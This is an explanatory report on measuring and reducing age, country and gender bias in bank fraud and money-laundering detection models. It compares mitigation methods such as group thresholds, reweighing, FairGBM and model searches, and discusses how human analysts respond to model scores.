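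Such estimates can be uncertain, as a study of mortgage lending shows. In *Decomposing Discrimination*, Rajamanickam (2026) analysed real applications from New York State in 2022 and estimated that the denial rate was 7.9 percentage points higher for Black applicants than for white ones. Differences in debt, income, credit score and loan-to-value ratio accounted for about 6.1 points. The remaining 1.9 points were a direct effect of race, with a 95% range of 0.1 to 3.6, so the direct effect might be close to zero. A Shapley analysis of the same data attributed only 0.8 points to race.

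There are two more reasons to treat those figures with caution. The data contain no credit scores, so Rajamanickam inferred them partly from lenders' reasons for denying loans, which means the inferred scores depend partly on the outcome they are supposed to help explain. Lenders also knew things about applicants that are missing from the data, and a missing factor moderately linked to both race and denial could explain the whole direct effect. A bank auditing its own model is better placed because it has every input the model received. It still has to make assumptions about how age affects behaviour, and *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026) notes that accurate maps of cause and effect are difficult to build.

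### A test on simulated payments

Multerer and colleagues applied this method to money laundering, with the sending account's country as the protected attribute. They used a simulated dataset from IBM with 5.1 million payments over 18 days, of which about 0.1% were laundering. The data contained no countries, so they inferred them from bank names or, failing that, from currencies. They summarised each account's behaviour in a single number, which is higher for accounts that make more payments and move more money.

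They tested XGBoost, a boosted-tree model that treats each payment as a row in a table, and two graph neural networks, GNN-GIN and GNN-PNA, which learn from the network of accounts. They trained each model on the basic payment data and then again with country and behaviour added. They measured performance by F1, which is high only if precision and recall are both high:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

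To measure the effect of country, they compared each of 21 countries with the United States. They expressed each effect as a percentage of the share of payments that the model would flag if every payment came from the United States, so an effect of 50% means 50% more flags. The last two columns give the median size of the effects across the 21 countries, ignoring whether they raised or lowered the number of flags.

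| Model | F1, basic data | F1 with country and behaviour | Direct effect of country | Effect through behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.15 | 0.19 | 2% | 51% |
| GNN-GIN | 0.20 | 0.42 | 39% | 21% |
| GNN-PNA | 0.56 | 0.58 | 10% | 15% |

GNN-GIN gained by far the most from the new features and also depended most on country directly. Changing the country from the United States to Saudi Arabia increased its flags more than fivefold. Laundering was 4.5 times as common among the simulated Saudi payments, so the model somewhat exaggerated a pattern in the data. France had the same laundering rate as the United States, but its direct effect was +171% and its indirect effect −141%, for a total of about +29%. An auditor who looked only at the total would miss how strongly the model reacted to the country itself.

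*Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022) argues that training a model to produce equal rates for two groups is almost never enough to control the separate effects. A bank's model could flag young and older customers equally often and still penalise youth, if young customers' behaviour looked safer.

The stated baseline flag rates are confusing. The paper reports them without units: 0.248 for the boosted trees and, for the two networks, 0.093 (GNN-GIN) and 0.035 (GNN-PNA). If these were proportions, XGBoost would flag a quarter of all payments. With only 0.1% of payments being laundering, its precision could then not exceed 0.4%, but the paper reports 14%. The share of payments flagged should be roughly

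base rate × recall / precision,

which gives 0.19% for XGBoost, 0.12% for GNN-GIN and 0.09% for GNN-PNA. The stated rates are about the right size only if they are percentages. An exact match isn't likely, because the baseline sets every country to the United States.

Setting the sending country to the United States changed the prediction for 0.15% of payments with XGBoost, 0.21% with GNN-GIN and 0.14% with GNN-PNA. The models flagged only about 0.1% to 0.2% of payments in the first place, so the number of changed predictions was about as large as the number of flags. Multerer and colleagues, however, call the shares of changed predictions small and describe predictions for many countries as highly stable.

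The study is better as a demonstration of the method than as evidence about real banks, because the countries are labels on invented payments. Three models are too few to establish that bigger gains bring more direct dependence, and XGBoost gained slightly more than GNN-PNA with a smaller direct effect. The researchers added country and behaviour together, so country's contribution can't be isolated from the F1 scores without testing a third version that includes behaviour but not country. The behaviour measure also covered the whole 18 days, including payments made after the one being scored, which a bank would not have in live use.

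### Is behaviour a fair reason?

Multerer and colleagues treat the attribute's direct effect as unfair and its effect through behaviour as possibly acceptable. *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination* (2022) likewise holds that a direct effect is always discriminatory, while whether an indirect effect is discriminatory depends on the variable it passes through. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017) calls an acceptable variable of this kind a "resolving variable". *State of the Art in Fair ML* (2018) explains that the protected attribute partly determines such a variable, but people don't consider the variable itself discriminatory.

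No calculation can settle whether a variable is acceptable in that sense, but a bank can look for evidence that it isn't. It should start by checking whether the behaviour signals the same risk in each group. Suppose 1,000 older and 3,000 young customers each send money to several new payees abroad, and 50 of the older customers (5%) and 30 of the young ones (1%) are mules. Many of the young customers are international students paying family and rent in another country. A model that pools everyone would give all 4,000 customers the average risk of 2%, which is twice the young customers' real risk and less than half the older customers'. Giving the model age, or preferably student status, would reduce false alarms among the young.

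The bank may also have caused the behaviour. The Dutch migrant church that waited eighteen months for an account had to use cash, and large cash deposits would later make it look suspicious. Past alerts are a clearer case, because if the bank used to check one group more, a count of those alerts carries the unequal checking into the new model. The count doesn't become fair to use just because it is labelled "behaviour".

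A threshold can exaggerate a small but real difference. Plecko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, give the example of a company that used to hire 49% of women and 51% of men. A model that uses only the applicant's sex gives women a score of 0.49 and men 0.51. With a threshold of 0.5, the company would reject every woman and hire every man. Fraud thresholds can have the same effect on groups whose scores lie close to the threshold, so a bank should measure direct and indirect effects on flags as well as scores.

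Plecko and Bareinboim distinguish two standards for a path that a business has good reason to use. Under weak business necessity, the decision may reproduce the difference that the path creates in the real outcome, but may not enlarge it. Strong business necessity also allows the decision to enlarge it. The weak standard seems the better starting point for behaviour in fraud models. If young customers' behaviour raises their flag rate by half but their mule rate by only a fifth, the bank should have to explain the excess. To make that comparison, the bank needs reliable labels, which again require random reviews.

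The claim that direct effects are always unfair is also open to doubt. As in the earlier example of new accounts, age may have a direct effect only because the model lacks the exact opening date. If the effect disappears once the bank adds that date, the bank no longer needs to use age.

### Removing, keeping or coarsening

The case for removing the attribute is strongest when retraining without it shows little loss of detection and a flag can cause someone to lose an account. Removing a small direct effect can have little impact on accuracy. In a simple linear example from Plečko and Bareinboim's *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (2024), an attribute with a direct effect of α widens the gap between two groups by α, and removing that effect raises the model's average squared error by α²/2. Removing an effect half as large therefore adds only a quarter as much error. Some loss of accuracy is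 normal, though, as Plečko and Bareinboim found that fairness and accuracy were almost always in tension on real datasets.

Gender is the easiest attribute to decide on because there is little evidence that it improves detection, and European law bans using it to treat a customer worse. A bank should leave it out of the model but keep it in a separate, restricted dataset for testing. Otherwise the bank won't be able to tell whether other variables are acting as proxies for gender.

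Keeping an attribute makes most sense when the same behaviour signals different risks in different groups, as with the students' foreign payments. Keeping it is also easier to defend when removing it would let many more crimes through and a flag leads only to a quick review. The bank should be able to show that the gain in detection is larger than chance would explain, and that it holds on cases that staff did not select because of the attribute.

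A bank can keep some of the information in an attribute by coarsening it, for example by merging 250 occupations into a dozen groups or replacing exact age with bands. This makes the results more stable, because the estimate for an occupation no longer depends on a handful of cases. But coarsening can also raise the scores of low-risk customers who are grouped with riskier ones. Suppose 2% of customers aged 18 to 21 are mules, 1% of those aged 22 to 25 and 0.5% of those aged 26 to 30. If the three groups are equally large, a single band from 18 to 30 has a rate of about 1.2%, and the bank rates a 28-year-old as more than twice as risky as she is. Narrow bands avoid this, but they can make a customer's score jump on a birthday that moves her into the next band.

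Occupation groups work best when they reflect why occupation is relevant to risk. For example, "handles a lot of cash" and "holds money for clients" describe possible ways to launder money. A group such as "low-paid services" mostly describes who the workers are and would probably still act as a proxy for sex or origin.

Trimming a proxy works similarly. Sharma's example is credit history, which helps predict repayment but also reveals age. A lender could cap its length, and a bank could do the same with customer tenure. A 35-year relationship shows that the customer is at least middle-aged, whereas "ten years or more" reveals much less and still separates established customers from new ones.

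Sharma, who works for the lender Upstart, also trains a model to make such adjustments automatically. In Californian census data, people with a low level of education were more likely to belong to one racial group, which made up about 12% of people overall but 29% at the most revealing education levels. One adjustment reduced the 29% to 16% and kept about three-quarters of what education had added to an income prediction. Sharma tested the method only on public and synthetic data. It also treats one feature at a time, so several adjusted features together could still reveal the group. The bank should therefore repeat the retraining and prediction tests after any coarsening or trimming.

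### Using age only to protect customers

A bank can also let age influence some decisions and not others. It could include age in the payment model, which looks for likely victims and can trigger a warning, a phone call or a short hold, but leave it out of models that lead to refusals, freezes or reports.

The separation has to cover the data passed between the models. Suppose an older woman receives two scam warnings in a month. If the mule model counts earlier alerts, those warnings raise her score, so her age indirectly counts against her. The bank would need to label protective alerts separately and exclude them from the other models' inputs.

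When an applicant's age points to a possible stolen identity, the bank could require a stronger identity check, such as a video call, instead of refusing to open the account. An honest 67-year-old would lose some time but still get her account, and the check would also protect victims of identity theft. The bank could also warn all customers in a young age group about mule recruitment without changing anyone's score.

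Extra fraud checks also burden the older customers they are meant to protect. These customers may wait more often for their own money, and some will reasonably object to being asked extra questions because of their age. Letting them release a held payment after a warning reduces the burden, but a scammer on the phone can persuade a victim to ignore the warning. The bank should also check that the extra holds prevent losses.

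A victim can also be a suspect. Someone caught in a romance scam may lose her savings and then forward other victims' money for the scammer, whom she trusts. A rule that bans age from mule detection could leave her undiscovered for longer. At OCBC, the Singapore bank where age influenced the mule score more than any other feature, removing it might make detection noticeably worse, but the published results don't include a model without it. If the older mules there are mostly vulnerable people whom criminals have deceived, the bank could use age to decide whom to call first, and require evidence from the payments themselves before freezing an account.

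## Reducing the differences

Even after a bank has decided which attributes to keep, its model may wrongly flag one group far more often than another. The bank can narrow the gap by changing the training data, constraining the training process, choosing among many trained models, or setting a separate threshold for each group. All four methods require past cases that record which group each person belongs to. Separate thresholds also require this information for every new decision, which makes them the legally riskiest option.

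| Method | What the bank changes | Needs the customer's age for each decision? | Legal risk for a strictly protected attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate thresholds | The cut-off for each group | Yes | High: the bank openly treats groups differently |
| Reweighting or resampling | The training data | No | Unsettled: the attribute shapes the model |
| Constraints | The training process | No | Unsettled: the attribute shapes the model |
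| Searching many models | The choice of model | No | Lowest: the attribute only helps to compare finished models |

### Separate thresholds

Without changing the model, the bank uses the scores of past cases in each group to choose a threshold that gives the group the false positive rate the bank wants. In an illustrative example, a bank receives 90,000 applications from people under 50, of which 1% are fraudulent, and 10,000 from people aged 50 or over, of which 2% are. It replaces a common threshold with separate ones that bring both groups' false positive rates to 4.8%.

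| | Common threshold | Separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Honest applicants refused, under 50 | 3,564 (4%) | 4,277 (4.8%) |
| Honest applicants refused, 50 and over | 1,176 (12%) | 470 (4.8%) |
| Frauds caught, under 50 | 450 (50%) | 477 (53%) |
| Frauds caught, 50 and over | 140 (70%) | 104 (52%) |

About 700 wrongful refusals move from older to younger applicants, and the total barely changes. The bank catches 581 frauds instead of 590, because 4.9% of the 742 older applicants it no longer flags are fraudsters, against 3.6% of the 740 younger applicants it newly flags.

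Under the common threshold, about 11% of flagged applicants in each group are fraudsters. Under separate thresholds, the figure is 18% for older applicants and 10% for younger ones, so the bank refuses younger people on weaker evidence. An identity thief who learns that the bank is more lenient with the over-50s might also exploit this by applying in an older person's name.

*Fairness vs Performance* (2026) finds that, if the scores are accurate, thresholds that differ by group give the best compromises between fairness and performance for a wide range of fairness measures. For some measures, however, the theoretically best rule favours people with a lower chance of success over people with a higher one. In fraud detection, that would mean clearing riskier applicants while refusing safer ones.

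Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, reached a similar result with American census data. Setting a separate threshold for each group on their best ordinary model matched or beat the other fairness methods they tried. According to *BiMi Sheets* (2025), their software equalises error rates exactly, but a bank can rely on this only for the cases it used to set the thresholds. *OT-FairBoost* (2026), which proposes a fairness method for training boosted trees, says that adjusting a finished model takes little computation but is generally suboptimal. Both views can be right, because thresholds can't repair a model that ranks one group's applicants badly, for instance because its training data included few of them.

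The method can also widen a small gap. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) applied one threshold tool to eight evaluations, two of them in lending and none in fraud. Where groups' rates of positive predictions differed by more than 20 percentage points, the tool narrowed the gap in 9 of 14 cases. Where they differed by less than 5 points, it widened the gap in 3 of 4. All five failures with large gaps disappeared when Narla either required a minimum group size or set the thresholds on data not used to train the model.

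These cut-offs don't transfer directly to fraud, because fraud models flag so few people that most would count as nearly fair on this scale. That includes the Dutch telecom model that wrongly flagged younger customers almost eight times as often. The advice about group size and fresh data still applies. Narla also found that identical runs gave different results, because the tool chooses at random between two thresholds for some cases. A bank would struggle to explain to a refused applicant why someone with the same score and age got an account.

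*Operationalizing Fairness* (Singh, Kalita and Singh, 2026) describes group thresholds in credit as illegal disparate treatment under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which is too sweeping for age. The Act expressly lets a creditor consider an applicant's age in the applicant's favour if they are 62 or over. A more lenient fraud threshold for a 67-year-old may therefore be lawful, but the exception doesn't cover a 55-year-old, and the Act has no similar exception for sex. In Europe, a stricter threshold for men would be very hard to defend, while Britain's broad exception for age makes age-based thresholds easier to defend there.

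Singh and colleagues keep a single threshold for everybody and choose it by minimising

α × share of real cases missed + β × false positive rate + γ × gap in true positive rates,

where α, β and γ express how much the organisation cares about each. If that threshold would flag more people than staff can handle, they raise it until the number fits. In over 80% of the configurations they tested, staff capacity alone determined the threshold, so the weight on fairness made no difference. Capacity would matter even more at a bank like OCBC, whose analysts can investigate at most one scored case in 200. With a single threshold under such a tight limit, any improvement has to come from the scores themselves.

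### Changing the training data

Reweighing, a standard method, weights the training cases so that fraud no longer appears related to age. Each case's weight is the number of cases with the same age group and fraud status that one would expect if fraud and age were unrelated, divided by the actual number. In the illustrative example, 1.1% of all applications are fraudulent, so one would expect 110 frauds among the 10,000 older applicants.

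| | Actual cases | Expected cases | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older, fraudulent | 200 | 110 | 0.55 |
| Older, honest | 9,800 | 9,890 | 1.01 |
| Younger, fraudulent | 900 | 990 | 1.10 |
| Younger, honest | 89,100 | 89,010 | 1.00 |

With these weights, both groups have a fraud rate of 1.1%, and the model is less likely to treat age or its proxies as a sign of fraud. Resampling also equalises the rates, but by discarding cases. To raise the younger group's fraud rate to 2%, the bank would have to discard 45,000 honest applications, about half of that group's total. Neither method guarantees equal error rates, because fraud may still be easier to detect in one group.

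Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness-Aware Data Valuation for Supervised Learning*, tried to address this with the same bank's real account-opening data that *FairGBM* uses. They trained one model to predict fraud and another to predict the applicant's age group, then measured how unsure each was about every training case. For a predicted probability p, the uncertainty is

E(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

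This equals 1 when the model is split 50/50 and about 0.29 when it is 95% sure. The weight of a case is a mix of its two uncertainties:

weight = α × E(fraud) + (1 − α) × E(age group)

An application that gives away the applicant's age therefore counts for less in training, as does one that teaches the fraud model little.

At a 5% false positive rate, this weighting detected the most fraud among models whose fairness ratio exceeded 0.8, ahead of standard reweighing and random discarding. At best, it improved the ratio by 40 percentage points over a baseline while lowering detection by less than one point. These results probably overstate what a bank would get, because Pombal and colleagues tried many more settings for their own method than for the alternatives and picked the best results on the test data. The method also roughly doubles training time because of the second model.

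### Constraints during training

A bank can also build the fairness requirement into training, which generally seems to be the cautious choice. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) compared methods on synthetic data with noise added to protect privacy, and found that training constraints preserved predictive performance but corrected less bias than changes to the data or to the finished model's outputs. *FairGBM*, a version of the LightGBM boosted-tree software, achieved larger gains on real applications.

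It solves a problem with using boosting to control false positive rates. In boosting, each new tree adjusts the scores slightly in the direction that reduces the model's errors fastest. A false positive rate gives no such direction because it is based on a count of the honest applicants who are flagged. Slightly lowering an honest applicant's score changes the rate only if the score crosses the threshold.

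*FairGBM* therefore replaces the count with a smooth stand-in. For an honest applicant with score f, in log-odds, the stand-in is log(1 + eᶠ). It is 0.13 at a score of −2, 0.69 at the threshold of 0, and 2.13 at a score of 2, so any reduction in an honest applicant's score lowers it. The training then minimises

prediction error + λ × gap between the groups' average stand-ins.

The multiplier λ is the price of unfairness. It starts at zero, and training repeats these steps:

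1. For every past applicant, calculate which change in score would most reduce the combined total.
2. Fit a small tree to those changes and add it to the model.
3. Measure the actual gap in false positive rates, using real counts instead of the stand-ins.
4. Raise λ in proportion to that gap.

Suppose older applicants have the higher false positive rate, and the current model gives an honest applicant a 20% probability of fraud. In ordinary boosting, the next tree's target correction is −0.2. If the multiplier λ has reached 0.5, the target becomes −0.3 for an honest older applicant and −0.1 for an honest younger one (ignoring an adjustment for group size). The method therefore narrows the gap by correcting honest older applicants' scores more and honest younger applicants' scores less. If the younger group's false positive rate overtakes the older group's, a second multiplier has the opposite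 effect.

*FairGBM* equalises the groups only at the threshold it uses in training, a score of 0, and moving the threshold afterwards would probably bring the gap back. To keep the overall false positive rate below 5% without moving the threshold, the researchers added the cap to training as another constraint, with its own multiplier, so that the scores shift to fit the threshold. As a result, a score of 0 no longer means a 50% chance of fraud. A bank that also uses its scores to estimate losses would have to recalibrate them, and a bank that changes its cap would have to retrain the model.

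The researchers trained 100 versions each of ordinary LightGBM and *FairGBM* on six months of applications, then chose among them by a weighted sum of detection and fairness in the seventh month. They again divided applicants at age 50. The table gives average results for the eighth month. The ratio is the lower of the two groups' false positive rates divided by the higher, so 1 means the rates are equal.

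| Weight on detection | Ordinary model: fraud caught | Ordinary model: ratio | *FairGBM*: fraud caught | *FairGBM*: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 67.3% | 0.36 | 66.6% | 0.80 |
| 75% | 61.1% | 0.67 | 65.9% | 0.88 |
| 50% | 55.8% | 0.78 | 64.7% | 0.90 |

In the top row, a bank facing 1,000 frauds would catch 666 instead of 673, a difference that chance could explain. The higher false positive rate would fall from 2.8 times the lower one to 1.25 times. With a stronger emphasis on fairness, the ratio fell to 0.90, but the model caught 26 fewer frauds per thousand than the ordinary model in the top row.

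Another constraint method, a grid search from Microsoft's Fairlearn toolkit, produced almost equal rates but caught only about 24% of fraud. *FairGBM* took 2.4 times as long to train as the ordinary model (3.5 hours against 1.4 for the full set of versions).

These are the best published results on this problem, but they cover one bank and one test month, and come from a company that sells fraud detection. Results also varied between selections. In the top row, the ratio had a standard deviation of 0.09, so a bank that trains its own version could easily end up at 0.7 or 0.9. The ratio also doesn't show who gained and who lost. Because the overall cap stayed at 5%, wrongful refusals most likely shifted towards younger applicants, as in the threshold example.

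### Searching many models

Models that catch the same amount of fraud can differ widely in fairness. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) explains that when a firm justifies its model by business need in a disparate-impact case, the plaintiff can respond that a "less discriminatory alternative" exists, meaning a model that would serve the firm equally well with less harm to the affected group. Some American courts have required the firm itself to make a "reasonable search" for one, according to *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025). Federal credit rules stopped recognising disparate impact in July 2026, but some state laws still do, and the European test of necessity raises much the same question.

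Cruz, Saleiro and colleagues (2021), in *Promoting Fairness through Hyperparameter Optimization*, turned a step that banks already take into such a search. Hyperparameters are the settings that engineers choose before training, such as the type of model, the number of trees and the share of honest cases to discard. Engineers normally try many combinations and keep the one that catches the most fraud. Cruz and colleagues instead scored each candidate by

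α × share of fraud caught + (1 − α) × ratio of false positive rates.

To save computing time, the search starts with 81 combinations and trains each on about 1% of the data. It keeps the best 27 and trains them on about 4%, then 9 on 11%, 3 on 33%, and the last one on all of it. It then repeats the process, starting with fewer combinations and more data, in case the best model performs well only when trained on a lot of data. One version also adjusts α during the search. If the combinations average 0.6 on detection but only 0.3 on fairness, it sets α to 0.35, which puts more weight on fairness.

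On six months of real account applications, again with age as the attribute and a 5% cap, the standard search found models that caught 68.4% of fraud with a ratio of 0.35. The version with adjustable α caught 64.0% with a ratio of 0.74. Cruz and colleagues describe this as a 111% relative gain in fairness for a 6% relative loss in performance. With the adjustable version, the bank would miss 44 more of every 1,000 frauds but approve 411 more honest older applicants a month. *FairGBM* achieved a better ratio at similar detection, though the two studies used different periods and settings.

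The search requires no extra training, works with any type of model and doesn't need applicants' ages when the bank makes decisions. Its main weakness is that a model can look fairer than it is by luck. Suppose 1,000 models are equally fair to older applicants, and each measurement has an independent random error of 3 percentage points. The best-looking model would then appear about 10 points better than it is. Real candidate models are tested on the same data, so the exaggeration would be smaller, but a bank should still check the chosen model on data from a later month that wasn't used to choose it.

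### More than one attribute

Evening out false positive rates across age groups may leave or create a gap between the sexes, or affect young men and older women differently. In *Multiple Attribute Fairness*, M Y, Ravindran and colleagues (2022) extended the use of separate thresholds to several attributes in a study of online payment fraud at the software company Adobe. The attributes were the payment's country and currency. The model used neither as an input, but its false positive rates still differed between countries.

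The procedure tests a range of thresholds for each group, such as 0.60 to 0.90 in steps of 0.01. It excludes thresholds that give a group a false positive rate far above the average, then picks the remaining threshold with the best detection for each group. It repeats these steps until every group's false positive rate is within two standard deviations of the average across groups. A bank can apply the procedure to each attribute separately or to every combination of attributes. Correcting for differences between currencies also removed most of the differences between countries, because the two attributes overlap.

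That tolerance suits an attribute with a hundred or more values, such as country, but not age bands. With five or fewer groups, no rate can be more than two standard deviations from the average, so any model would pass, even one that flagged every honest person in one band and nobody in the others. M Y and colleagues also accept combinations with as few as 100 transactions. At that size, a false positive rate of 5% is uncertain by about 4 percentage points either way.

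*Debiasing Credit Scoring using Evolutionary Algorithms* (Kingsman, 2021) measured how fairness requirements affect accuracy, separately and together, using mortgage data with race and gender as the protected attributes. Models without fairness requirements reached 86.8% accuracy. Requiring nearly equal approval rates lowered accuracy to 85.3%, and requiring nearly equal true positive rates lowered it to 86.3%. Requiring both lowered it to 74.5%, and no model met both along with a third requirement of equal overall error rates.

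The search method may account for part of that loss, since ordinary logistic regression reached 90.8% on the same data. Still, the results suggest that a bank can often meet one criterion for two attributes with only a modest loss, but may not be able to meet several criteria at once. This is another reason to choose the criterion before the method.

### Eight methods compared in credit scoring

*Fairness in Credit Scoring* (Kozodoi, Jacob and Lessmann, 2021) compared eight methods on seven real credit datasets, with between 1,000 and 307,511 applicants each. It divided applicants into those under 25 and those 25 or older, measured fairness by the gap in error rates between the two groups, and estimated the lender's profit. The table gives average changes compared with an ordinary scoring model.

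| Method | What it does | Profit | Error-rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | Weights the training cases | −23% | −61% |
| Disparate impact remover | Rescales features so that the groups look alike | −11% | −5% |
| Prejudice remover | Penalises dependence on age during training | −4% | −9% |
| Adversarial debiasing | Trains against a second model that guesses age from the score | −14% | −3% |
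| Meta fair algorithm | Sets a minimum ratio between the groups during training | −7% | +21% |
| Reject option classification | Changes borderline decisions in favour of the disadvantaged group | −31% | −75% |
| Equalised odds processor | Adjusts cut-offs to equalise error rates | −60% | +11% |
| Platt scaling by group | Recalibrates each group's scores | −27% | +108% |

By this measure, three of the eight methods widened the gap they were meant to close, including the equalised odds processor, which is related to the group thresholds that did so well in Cruz and Hardt's tests. Small groups may explain part of the contrast. Applicants under 25 made up only 2% to 20% of the credit datasets, while Cruz and Hardt had large census samples. A bank can't assume that a method that worked elsewhere will work on its own data. *Explainable post-training bias mitigation with distribution-based fairness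 metrics* (2025) also found no method that was best overall in tests that included bank marketing data with age as the attribute.

Kozodoi and colleagues could bring the error-rate gap below 0.2 at an average cost of 4.9% of profit, but eliminating it cost more than 35%. The *FairGBM* results follow the same general pattern, with most of the improvement in fairness coming at almost no loss of performance. The 0.2 target is useless for fraud, because it allows a gap of 20 percentage points, and a bank that caps false positives at 5% is nearly always below that.

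Another flaw in the gap measure is that opposite differences cancel, because it adds the difference in false positive rates to the difference in true positive rates before taking the absolute value. A model that gave one group a false positive rate 10 points higher and a true positive rate 10 points lower would score as perfectly fair. A fraud team should report the two differences separately.

### What American lenders do

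Most lenders use none of the newer methods. In 35 interviews with engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors, Black and colleagues found that the usual remedy is "drop-one" analysis, in which the lender retrains the model without each feature in turn. A former regulator said companies rarely go further. Several engineers considered the method outdated for complex models.

Proxies can overlap. If a student account and a short customer history both reveal that a customer is young, the lender would have to remove both to keep the model from inferring age from them. For a model with 280 features, like OCBC's, testing the removal of each feature takes 280 retrainings, while testing every pair takes 39,060.

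A few firms do much more. They develop thousands of candidate models and choose the fairest one whose performance is within 1% to 2% of the best. Other firms accept no loss of performance, and one vendor had heard modellers argue that a change of 0.000001 in the AUC was meaningful. Yet some firms let a model's performance decline by 2.5% or 5% over time before they retrain it, and interviewees asked why firms could not accept a similar loss to reduce discrimination.

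Fear of disparate treatment keeps lenders from using most other methods. Many interpret the ban on decisions based on race or sex to mean that such data must not influence how they build a model, which would rule out reweighting and training constraints. Black and colleagues disagree with that reading, but it shapes what firms do. Many keep protected data from the people who build models and leave testing to a separate team. The builders may learn only that they must change the model, not what was wrong with it. One firm gives its builders an automatic bias estimate but limits how often they can use it, so that they can't work out customers' race by trial and error.

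Lawyers more readily accept searching among models that have already been trained. One engineer's legal department approved a search that used demographic data only to score candidate models after training. Another engineer's firm, however, used adversarial training and found it far more effective than drop-one analysis. In both cases, the fair-lending team only advises, and business managers decide whether to adopt the fairer model.

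### What carries over to fraud teams

The search for alternative models is the lending remedy that best suits fraud detection, because fraud teams already compare many models and don't have to estimate customers' ages as lenders do with race. A team should state the loss in performance it will accept as the number of additional frauds missed at its actual threshold, because the AUC averages over thresholds that a fraud team would never use. For a model that catches 670 frauds, a tolerance of 1% to 2% means missing 7 to 13 more. *FairGBM*'s most detection-focused version would just about qualify, with a relative loss of 1%, but the fairer models from Cruz and colleagues' search would exceed the tolerance, with a loss of 6%.

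Strictly separating model builders from protected data makes less sense for age when the law allows a fraud model to use it. For gender, a bank can still give the builders test results without letting them use gender as an input. Drop-one analysis is a quick check for one dominant proxy, but a team that relies on it alone will miss combinations of variables that together act as a proxy.

Fraud teams may not face the same pressure as lenders to reduce these differences. Interviewees said that regular examinations by regulators, more than lawsuits, made lenders test their models and look for alternatives. Fraud teams have mostly worked without comparable examinations. The interviews took place before the federal rule changed in 2026, so even lenders may now do less. A bank that wants its fraud team to test models and look for alternatives will probably have to specify in its own model approval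 process which test to run, how large a difference to accept and who decides.

Reweighting, constraints, thresholds and model searches do not correct the labels in a money-laundering model's data. They would all count wrongly reported customers as real cases, so a model could flag every one of those customers again and still show equal false positive rates.

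## Reviewing alerts and watching the model in use

An analyst's decision on an alert determines what happens to the customer, and it often becomes a label for training the next model. Human review can therefore correct a model's unequal errors or add to them. Suppose a model flags 300 innocent older customers and 100 innocent younger ones in a month, and the bank restricts the account of every flagged customer its analysts don't clear.

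| Innocent customers whom analysts clear | Older customers wrongly restricted | Younger customers wrongly restricted |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of both groups | 60 | 20 |
| 95% of older, 85% of younger | 15 | 15 |
| 70% of older, 90% of younger | 90 | 10 |

In the first row, review clears most innocent people but leaves the ratio at three to one. In the second row it removes the gap, and in the third it widens the ratio to nine to one. A bank that measures only the model's alerts can't tell which row matches its own review process, so it should calculate the error rates again after review.

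### How scores and explanations sway people

Few experiments have involved professional fraud analysts. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) reports one with three analysts who review card payments for a large online retailer. They review the payments that are hard for the retailer's model to classify, about 15% of which are fraudulent. The analysts judged 500 past payments under each of seven conditions: the payment data alone, then the data with the model's score, and then the score with one of five explanations. Three explanations came from standard methods, including TreeSHAP. The other two were fakes, one listing random features and the other irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the time of payment.

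| What the analysts saw | Average time | False positive rate | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 79 seconds | 18.7% | 48.6% |
| Data and score | 51 seconds | 12.0% | 49.3% |
| Data, score and TreeSHAP explanation | 67 seconds | 10.6% | 38.4% |
| Data, score and irrelevant explanation | 62 seconds | 9.5% | 29.9% |

With the score, the analysts worked faster and rejected fewer legitimate payments. The genuine explanations slowed them down again and did not significantly improve their decisions, and the researchers judged that fake explanations worked about as well. Yet the genuine explanations made the analysts more confident. They felt sure of 12% of their decisions with data alone, 24% with the score, and 27% to 36% with a genuine explanation.

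Each condition included only about 75 frauds, so the lower detection rate with TreeSHAP could be due to chance. The analysts also went through the conditions in the same order, so practice may account for some of the extra speed.

*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) reports an earlier experiment with the same analysts, in which accuracy instead fell from 62% to 51% when they saw the score. Half of the payments in that sample were fraudulent, so approving every payment would have been right 50% of the time. In the later sample, it would have been right 85% of the time, a higher accuracy than in any condition tested. If a score makes analysts approve more payments, it can lower accuracy in the first sample and raise it in the second.

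The main results of both experiments pool all customers, so they don't show whether a score affects decisions about older and younger people differently. The closest evidence comes from hiring and lending. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants. Some worked alone, while others had advice from either a "fair" model that didn't use gender or nationality or a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans.

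Working alone, the professionals favoured women and Germans. The fair model removed the preference for women but not the one for Germans, and the generic model replaced the preference for women with one for men. The researchers had warned users of the generic model that it could lead them to discriminate, but people followed it as often as the fair one. They also overrode both models to suit their own preferences. All the professionals could see each applicant's gender and nationality, so removing an attribute from the model did not stop it from influencing their decisions.

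Telling people how fair a recommendation is may help a little. In an experiment on parole decisions, *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) found that this slightly improved decisions but did not significantly reduce people's tendency to defer to the system.

### The money-mule system at OCBC

OCBC's mule-detection system gives analysts a score and a written explanation. Zhang and colleagues trained it on data from January 2025 onwards and tested it on four weeks in December 2025. On cases that analysts had reviewed, its precision was 91%. In its first month of live use, it sent 302 alerts to a team of three analysts, up from 211 a month under the bank's earlier rules. The analysts confirmed 89% of the alerts, compared with 61% under the earlier rules. Confirmed mules rose from about 129 to 269 a month, and customers flagged by mistake fell from about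 82 to 33.

That is a large improvement, but the analysts who confirmed the alerts could see the system's explanations. If the explanations led them to confirm doubtful cases, the 89% is too high. The bank could check by having other analysts review a sample of alerts without seeing the scores or explanations.

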